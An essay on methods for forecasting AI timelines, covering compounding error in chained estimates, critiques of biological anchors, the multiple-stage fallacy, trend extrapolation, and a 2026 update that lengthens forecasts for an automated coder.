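*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* explains when a long chain of estimates works. If five numbers are each off by a factor of two, in random directions, their product will typically be off by a factor of four to five. As an example, the post estimates the number of car dealerships in the United States. It assumes that 300 million people each buy a car every five years, that each sale takes two hours of a salesperson's time, and that each dealership has ten salespeople who each work 2,000 hours a year. The result is 6,000, but the post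 gives the real number as 60,000. Dealerships probably have fewer salespeople than it assumed and sales probably take longer, and both errors would make the estimate too low.

The post's main objection to biological anchors is that errors can cancel only if each estimate has some connection to the truth, so one unfounded number ruins the product and averaging several unfounded thresholds doesn't help. Its example is the evolution anchor, in which more than 90% of the computation comes from nematodes, tiny worms whose brains have no obvious bearing on how much compute a human-level AI needs. Astral Codex Ten replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel, and that keeping only the human-brain anchor with an effective horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. This reply shows that including the nematodes had little effect on the forecast date, but not that the brain anchor is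 sound.

Long chains of probabilities are also misleading because the number of steps largely determines the answer. Someone who splits a claim into ten steps and gives each an 80% chance gets 11% for the whole claim. At 90% per step the answer is 35%, and at 97% it is 74%, but few people are comfortable writing 97% ten times in a row.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. He describes several mistakes that tend to occur together. Forecasters forget that each probability should assume that all earlier steps have succeeded, which often makes the next step much more likely. They also avoid probabilities close to 100% and leave out other routes to the same result. His example was the forecaster Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had divided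 the path to the nomination into six stages and given Trump about even odds at each.

Leaving out other routes to a capability can affect a forecast as much as the number of steps does. Yudkowsky expected transformative AI before Cotra's date because he thought either existing methods would succeed quickly or researchers would find better ones in the meantime. If two independent routes each have a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 64%. As Astral Codex Ten observes, existing methods have advanced faster than Cotra assumed, so Yudkowsky's conclusion has held up better than hers, even though the new methods he expected haven't appeared.

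The two warnings concern different calculations. Multiplying uncertain quantities widens the range of possible dates in both directions, so a forecaster should report a wider interval. Multiplying probabilities biases the resulting probability downwards, and a wider interval doesn't correct that. The forecaster has to reconsider each conditional probability and add any routes to the capability that the calculation left out.

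Some forecasters respond by relying less on explanations and more on steady trends. A measured trend reflects spending, hardware, algorithms and causes that nobody has thought of, so a forecaster can extend it without estimating each one. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, defenders of this approach cite Moore's law, US economic growth and the spread of solar panels. One commenter concedes that every trend ends but says people who predict that a trend will stop have a worse record than people who predict it will continue.

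A skeptic there replies that extending a fitted line has a poor record too. Neither side gives statistics, and the famous examples are a biased sample because people remember trends that lasted, such as Moore's law. METR's trend is also less steady than the argument requires, as its doubling time has more than halved since 2024. While compute keeps growing as before, explaining the trend may add little to extrapolating it. But forecasters have reason to expect compute growth to change after 2028, and they need some explanation to predict the trend from then on.

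*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses both approaches and then corrects for what the model may have missed. The project's earlier model predicted a superhuman coder by December 2028, but Lifland put his own median at 2030 to allow for unknown errors, and he now thinks 2030 looks closer to right. He has lengthened his new forecast for the same reason, though by less. Another author, Brendan Halstead, thought his version of the model was too confident in giving a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, so he reduced these to 60% and 80%.
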